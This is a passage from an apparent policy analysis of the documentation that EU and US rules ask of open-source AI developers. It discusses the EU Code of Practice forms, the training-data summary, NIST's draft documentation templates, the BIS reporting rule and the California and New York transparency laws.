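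Some small developers may find it harder to work out whether they have to fill in any documentation than to fill it in. The guide devotes far more space to who counts as a provider and which exemptions apply than to the two duties that remain for open-source models. It comes with an interactive tool to help developers, but leaves unresolved what counts as commercial activity.

### Who signs for a collaboration?

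Both formats require an identifiable provider. The developer must enter a legal name in the Form and a name and contact details in the template. An earlier version, the table of required information in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, was more flexible and allowed for several providers and separate owners.

Participants at a meeting on the first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code said that open-source projects typically lack a stable core group of maintainers and so cannot run long-term compliance policies. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, recorded the objection in *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024). It concerned a measure that would have made model developers responsible for reducing copyright infringement in other firms' products. The measure exempted small and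 medium-sized firms, and the second draft dropped the requirement to pass such duties on.

Keeping documents current poses the same difficulty. According to the guide, a developer who trains a released model on more data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. A volunteer group that has moved on to other work may have nobody to do this. But a model that nobody trains further needs no such updates, and one summary can cover several versions trained on the same data.

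A developer who controls only part of the development chain can still complete the template. SmolLM3's datasets came from many organisations, each with its own approach to opt-outs and filtering. Hugging Face explained this in its summary and said that the crawled text came from Common Crawl, a free web archive that follows robots.txt, the file that sets out what crawlers may copy from a website. Blankvoort and colleagues scored this part of the summary 92 percent for transparency.

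The researchers were less generous to SpeakLeash, which referred readers to separate papers for details of Bielik's public datasets. They deducted marks because the summary itself did not contain the information, and advised developers not to use links in place of answers. Their grades do not bind the AI Office, but if it took the same view, open developers would have to copy out information they had already published elsewhere.

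### The copyright policy

Hugging Face considers the copyright policy's lack of a compulsory form part of the problem. In its comments on the first draft, it warned that requiring every developer to write its own policy would lead to fragmentation. It preferred common guidance on what an acceptable policy looks like at each stage of development. In March 2025, Hugging Face added that a policy on EU copyright law was uniquely difficult for organisations whose releases have open-ended uses in many jurisdictions. It also complained that the third draft was less clear than the second about exemptions for small firms.

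The point about jurisdictions is only partly convincing. The copyright duty concerns EU law, so a developer does not have to work out what the law requires in every country where someone might download the model. But the developer cannot foresee what people who download the model will do with it, which makes it harder to decide what safeguards are enough.

The guide's checklist shows how much of the Code's copyright chapter applies to a project like SmolLM3. The rules on crawling would not apply, because they cover developers who gather web data themselves and Hugging Face used existing datasets. It would still need a written policy, a warning to users about infringement, proportionate safeguards against reproducing protected text, and a contact point for complaints. The contact point is probably the hardest for a volunteer project, because somebody has to keep answering complaints. COMMUNIA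 objected to the rules on outputs for a different reason, arguing in *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* that the Act's copyright duty concerns the material that goes into a model, not its output.

### Redundant paperwork and public information

Hugging Face's main objection to the technical documentation was that some requirements repeated information open-source developers already published, while adding administrative work. When the third draft of the Code appeared in March 2025, Hugging Face welcomed the exemption of open-source models without systemic risk from the proposed format.

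The exemption in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) followed Article 53(2) of the Act, as did the one in the second draft of December 2024. The third draft's new element was the Form, a standard document that replaced the second draft's table. Signatories had to use it under the third draft, but the final Code made the layout optional.

The redundancy argument is strong for some of the Form and weak for the rest. Anyone with a model's files can work out its architecture and number of parameters, and the licence is normally in the repository. Some developers publish much more. Hugging Face's post announcing SmolLM3, for example, includes architecture details and the exact mixtures of training data. But open weights do not show why a developer made its design choices, how it checked the data for illegal content, or how much energy it used.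 Unless the developer has documented these things elsewhere, asking for them in the Form is not redundant.

Hugging Face also criticised the third draft for reducing what other developers had to disclose. It objected that developers no longer had to tell downstream providers what was in their training data. It said the draft restricted information on energy use, evaluations, and measures against personal or prohibited data to authorities, and it wanted downstream providers to receive this information too.

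The drafts support only part of this criticism. The second draft had already reserved energy use, test results and the handling of harmful data for authorities. But the third draft did remove several items altogether, including:

- the location of the training hardware and the estimated carbon emissions
- the names of web crawlers
- the share of data from each kind of source
- for models without systemic risk, a description of all tests and their results

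The final Form does not restore them. The omission of test results is odd, because Article 53(1)(a) requires technical documentation to include the results of the model's evaluation. Downstream providers do get the type and broad origin of the data and a general account of how the developer processed it.

Hugging Face's wish for an exemption from the Form is consistent with its wish for more disclosure. The Form is a mostly confidential record for authorities and business customers, so researchers and the public learn nothing when a developer completes it, but they do learn from a well-documented open repository. In its comments on the first draft, Hugging Face had asked for more of the information to go to outsiders, including through public documentation.

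A developer who describes its training data openly may attract more legal scrutiny than a rival who does not, and Hugging Face argued that wider disclosure rules would help make competition fairer. It also argued that downstream firms need to know what is in the training data so that they do not test a model on questions from that data.

This position depends on open developers publishing the information. The Act leaves that up to them, apart from the training-data summary and the minimum needed for the exemption.

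### How complete are model cards?

Many developers on Hugging Face publish very little documentation. A 2024 study by Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards from the site. According to the summary by Blankvoort and colleagues, only 44.2 percent of models had a card, and the cards varied widely in structure and often lacked expected information.

The share has risen since. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, counted about 2.3 million models on Hugging Face in December 2025, of which about 754,000, or a third, had no card. The two studies may not have counted in exactly the same way, but the difference is large.

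Bajcsy and Keyrouz then compared the headings in three samples of cards with draft templates from NIST, the US standards agency. The first sample had 39 cards for the most downloaded or most liked models, the second had 92 cards for models with one to 100,000 downloads, and the third had 16 cards spread evenly across the download ranking.

The test was lenient. A card passed if at least one of its headings overlapped with a template heading by at least a quarter of the heading's length. Even so, only 54 percent of the popular cards passed for the model template and 56 percent for the dataset template. In the sample of 92, 35 percent passed for each template. A second way of comparing headings gave lower results for both groups.

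The samples are small, and headings are an imperfect guide to content. A card could fail because the right information is under an unusual heading, or pass with nothing under a matching one. The study does not report how often developers leave each field blank, but the two most common words across almost 1.6 million cards were "information" and "needed". This is probably because Hugging Face's default card has the phrase "More Information Needed" wherever the developer has not written an answer.

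These figures show that developers who publish a model do not always document it. A form would largely duplicate the documentation of a project like SmolLM3, but would add a good deal to a repository that contains weights and an almost empty card. The figures do not refute Hugging Face's argument about redundancy, however, because most of the models on its site are probably too small or specialised to count as general-purpose under the Act.

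### The case for fuller and more uniform disclosure

COMMUNIA thought the second draft of the Code left too much information private. The draft required developers to put details in an internal copyright policy to help rights holders enforce their rights, but COMMUNIA pointed out that rights holders cannot use information they never see. It wanted developers to publish the names of all their crawlers, the piracy sites they excluded, and the opt-out methods they honoured, with the date they began honouring each one. The final Code only encourages developers to publish a summary of the policy.

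Most of this would have meant little work for a developer like Hugging Face on SmolLM3, because it did not run a crawler. The work would fall mainly on companies that collect their own web data. COMMUNIA also tried to protect users of open datasets, asking that developers not have to make copyright enquiries of those datasets' publishers when the data is under a free licence, unless the two sides had negotiated a contract. Developers would still have to respect opt-outs themselves.

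Blankvoort and colleagues argued for uniformity after finding that the template's open-ended questions led developers to present the same information in different ways, which made summaries hard to compare. The summaries were also hard to find because the Commission has not specified one place for them. They recommended more structured questions, fuller instructions, and a central EU website where developers could complete the summary and the public could find it.

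Hugging Face accepts part of this reasoning. In 2024 it argued that a patchwork of opt-out systems makes it harder for small developers to find the tools and standards they need. In 2025 it argued that small developers benefit from clear rules they can follow without a large legal team. A common format can save a small developer from guessing what a regulator wants. It can also create duplicate work, depending largely on whether the developer can answer with a link to its own repository.

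## What have open developers asked for in the United States?

Hugging Face has given its views on US documentation policy mainly in replies to federal consultations. In May 2026, its own list of policy submissions had 22 US entries, 18 to the executive branch and four to Congress. None concerned a state law. Hugging Face was more supportive of documentation standards in these replies than in its comments on the EU's Code of Practice, probably in part because most of the US documents under discussion were voluntary.

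### Hugging Face's requests to federal agencies

In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on internet policy, asked for comments on open-weight models. Hugging Face recommended that developers keep information about their systems up to date and publicly disclose biases and vulnerabilities as they find them. It argued that outsiders can find flaws more easily when the training data, weights and test procedures are all public, but that poor documentation reduces this benefit. It also encouraged organisations that adopt open models to keep an inventory of them, and suggested one for the federal government.

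Updates are hard to deliver once copies of a model are circulating. Hugging Face noted that a hosting platform can add a warning to a model's page, restrict downloads or remove the model, but people who share a model directly between their computers by torrent need another way to pass on corrections. The point is sound, though it also favours Hugging Face, which runs the largest such platform.

In the same consultation, EleutherAI warned that restrictions on open-weight models would be costly and bring comparatively little benefit, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*. It also said that open models let people check the training process and data for signs that a model is unsafe for a particular use. Both points support letting developers release weights, but we can't infer from them what EleutherAI thinks of US documentation requirements.

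Hugging Face used its strongest wording in June 2024, in comments on draft guidance about generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It recommended a mandate for developers to document their models' intended scope and capabilities (Hugging Face, 2024). Developers would then report any departure from that description as a flaw and fix it. Hugging Face also supported records of data sources and licences, and complained that developers disclosed too little about energy use.

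The guidance was voluntary, so even a "mandate" in it would not have been binding. Still, the recommendation is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of required documentation. It is also in tension with the 2023 coalition's argument that a research model often has no fixed purpose. A developer can say what it designed and tested a model to do, but if people use an open-weight model for something else, a poor result is not obviously a flaw.

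### Model cards as a bill of materials

The following March, when the White House was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan, Hugging Face (2025) asked it to support "strong documentation and transparency standards", so that anyone using AI where security matters would know enough about how a system was developed to identify risks before deploying it. The company wrote that model cards and training information could play a role in AI security similar to that of the software bill of materials.

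A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program, including code taken from elsewhere. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, a company can search its lists to see which of its programs contain that component. An equivalent for AI would let a hospital or bank check whether its model was built on a base model or dataset later found to have a problem.

The comparison with a software bill of materials works well for a model's origins and versions, but less well for its behaviour. A programmer can usually replace a faulty software library, but a developer can't simply remove a bad dataset from a trained model. Knowing which datasets a model was trained on also doesn't show what it learned from them. A bill of materials is useful because software can search it, whereas many model cards are free text under whatever headings the author chose.

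Hugging Face lists an April 2025 reply to NIST about the agency's plan to draft AI standards, including one on documentation. Its comments that September on a companion standard, for testing AI systems, show its preferences more clearly. Hugging Face (2025) asked NIST to build on model cards and dataset cards "rather than creating parallel systems", and to have developers present results in forms that both people and machines can read. It wanted guidance for organisations with few resources, including cost-benefit analyses and examples of how shared infrastructure could help them. It also proposed trying out parts of the standard on existing platforms, such as its own, before NIST finalised it.

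### The proposed federal reporting rule

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed compulsory reporting for developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters, but the rule never took effect. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* describes quarterly notices covering plans for the next six months, followed by questions from the bureau. The rule would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to fast-networked clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at full theoretical speed, would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

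Mozilla (2024), the non-profit group behind the Firefox browser, asked how this would work for a project with no owner. It gave the example of an American who contributes to a large open project in their spare time. The project later crosses the threshold, but the contributor may not know who started it, where that person lives or what the project plans to do next. Mozilla wanted the bureau to explain what such a contributor would have to do. It also wanted a definition of "planned", because a start-up may have an idea for a model long before it has the money to train it.

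The volunteer's case is unlikely to arise, because the threshold is about 4,500 times the training compute of EleutherAI's Pythia-12B and training on that scale needs a funder. Mozilla's question about security applied more widely. The bureau wanted to know how companies protect their models from cyberattack, which assumes that the models are private.

Mozilla did not object to reporting itself. It suggested that the bureau also ask about training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In return, it wanted the bureau to review the threshold at least every six months so that the rule would continue to cover only the most advanced models.

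Hugging Face's list includes a comment on the same rule, which would have carried out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the rule does not appear to have become final.

### NIST's draft templates

NIST kept working on documentation under the new administration. In March 2025, it announced its "zero drafts", early versions of standards that it writes with public input and then hands to private standards bodies. NIST published its *Extended Outline* (2025) for the documentation standard that September and the full draft, AI 300-1, in July 2026.

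According to *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), the draft covers public documents about datasets and models, whether or not the dataset or model is itself public. It does not cover complete AI systems, such as a chatbot with its safety filters. NIST follows the conventions of international standards, so the draft often uses "shall" to mark what a document must contain before its author can claim that it conforms to the standard, but the word creates no legal duty.

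There are two templates. The one for datasets has seven main fields, and the one for models has eight: identification, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. Only identification is compulsory in either template, so a developer could produce a conforming model document that gave little more than a name and version number.

Anyone can adapt a template by writing a "profile" for an industry, type of model or country. A profile can add fields or make optional ones compulsory, but cannot relax the basic template. NIST supplies a default profile for each template, with dozens of more specific fields. Its model profile always requires a short description and a version number for the document itself, and requires the licence if outsiders can get the model under particular terms. It recommends including information about training and evaluation.

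The default dataset profile is more demanding, particularly for people who publish their data. It must include a version number and release date if outsiders can access the dataset; otherwise, these are optional. It must also include a risk analysis if somebody has publicly traced harm to that dataset or a similar one, which is much easier to do when the data is open to inspection, as the reporter who investigated Lensa found. A company documenting a model can relax the dataset requirements for information it does not have or cannot reveal. These requirements don't add much work, but a developer with open data has more fields to complete than one with secret data.

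The draft fits Hugging Face's earlier requests quite well. Its separate templates match Hugging Face's separate model and dataset cards, NIST recommends versions for both people and machines, and developers can answer a field by linking to another document. Linking would save a small team from copying out its existing documentation, which was the problem with how researchers graded SpeakLeash's EU summary. But an ordinary model card would not automatically conform. If it contains information that belongs in one of NIST's fields, the card must include that field and either put the information there or point to it, so some authors would need to rearrange their cards.

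NIST also advises organisations to scale their documentation work to their size and capacity, and warns that an unmanageable process can exhaust their resources and endanger the model. Some of its other advice suits a larger organisation, such as appointing "documentarians" to coordinate the work, gathering accounts from several specialists, and not leaving the job to one person. A documentarian can have other roles, but in a team of five the coordinator and most of the specialists may be the same person.

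### Do standard formats save time?

NIST gives saving effort as a main reason for the project. Amironesei and Dunietz write that many stakeholders, "most notably from industry", strongly indicated that standard practices would reduce the time, effort and expertise needed to write and use documentation. They do not measure the saving. The claim is plausible for readers, who could compare models without learning a new layout each time. It is less certain for a small developer that publishes one model a year, because it would have to learn the format and would rarely reuse it.

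Elsewhere in the draft, they say more cautiously that more extensive documentation usually takes more time and money, though a thorough record can save work later. Documentation can delay a release, or speed one up if staff would otherwise have to search for the information.

Industry groups also commented on the 2025 outline. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) supported voluntary, industry-led standards. BSA, which represents software companies, asked for tiered documentation and more protection for proprietary information. Hugging Face and EleutherAI, the open developers with the most to say about fixed formats, do not appear to have published comments on the outline or the July draft.

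The comment period ended on 16 September 2026, and NIST does not appear to have released a final version since. Once it does, it will send the document to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. That committee would have to propose it as a new project, and the international body would have to accept it. Other members could then change it, and NIST would have no special control over the result.

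### State laws and federal proposals

Two California AI documentation laws, SB 53 and AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

| Law | Threshold | Required documents | Open-source exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Public report on each new model; larger developers also publish a safety framework | None |
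| AB 2013 | Generative AI offered to the public in California and released since 2022; no compute or revenue minimum | Public summary of training data | None |
| RAISE Act | More than 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue for the main duties | Public safety framework and reports of serious incidents | None |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover almost none of the models discussed so far. Training SmolLM3 took about a five-hundredth of the compute threshold, and even Llama 3.1 405B took less than 40 percent of it. In California, a small company that exceeded the threshold would have to publish a fairly short report listing a contact method, the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A decent model card already includes most of this. SB 53's fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to developers above the revenue threshold.

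AB 2013 matters more to small open developers. It applies whether or not users pay, and it counts anyone who substantially modifies a system, including by fine-tuning it, as a developer. Pythia, which is too small to count as general-purpose under the EU's indicator, could therefore need a summary in California. So could a hobbyist's fine-tuned version of SmolLM3, although the EU would not treat the hobbyist as a new provider. This is arguable, because the law refers to AI "systems" and "services", and a file of weights alone may be neither.

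The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected the data. California does not prescribe a form, so a developer can publish a web page in its own words. Hugging Face's EU summary for SmolLM3 would supply much of the content. AB 2013 has no penalty of its own, but the state could probably enforce it through California's general law on unfair business practices.

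Open developers do not appear to have taken public positions on the documentation duties in these three laws. In August 2024, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face jointly raised concerns about SB 1047, an earlier California bill with much heavier safety duties, which the governor vetoed. Their objections are not good evidence of what they think about SB 53, which dropped many of those duties.

In Congress, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023 would have required the Federal Trade Commission to set rules on what developers publish about training data and testing, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked advisers to draft legislation that would override some of them. The order itself could not repeal a state law. Hugging Face lists no submission on the 2023 bill or on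 overriding state laws.

### A voluntary template and a compulsory form

The difference is clearest for a team of five that releases a small open-source language model in both markets, one just large enough to count as general-purpose in the EU.

| | NIST's basic model template | EU training-data summary |
|---|---|---|
| Must the team complete it? | No | Yes, if the release is a commercial activity |
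| Minimum content | Enough to identify the model | Details of the developer and model, kinds and amounts of data, sources, copyright opt-outs and removal of illegal content |
| Who checks it? | Nobody, unless a customer or certifier does | The AI Office |
| If required information is missing | The team cannot claim conformity | The AI Office can order a correction or impose a fine |

The NIST template is easy to complete because it requires so little, but a team that did only the minimum would tell its users almost nothing. Filling in the recommended fields would take much more work, though the team could choose which ones were worth it and stop when it ran out of time.

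NIST's draft is unclear about whether a document may include a heading with nothing under it. One clause requires the author to fill in any field the document includes, but a later one allows a document to conform to a profile even if a recommended field is "missing or empty". Until NIST resolves this, a team starting from Hugging Face's default card would be safer deleting an unanswered heading than leaving "More Information Needed" beneath it.

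The template could also become less voluntary in practice. Amironesei and Dunietz note that a certification scheme can make NIST's recommended fields compulsory, and a large customer could require them in a contract. If the team then left the extra fields blank, it would lose the certificate or the sale, though a regulator would not fine it.
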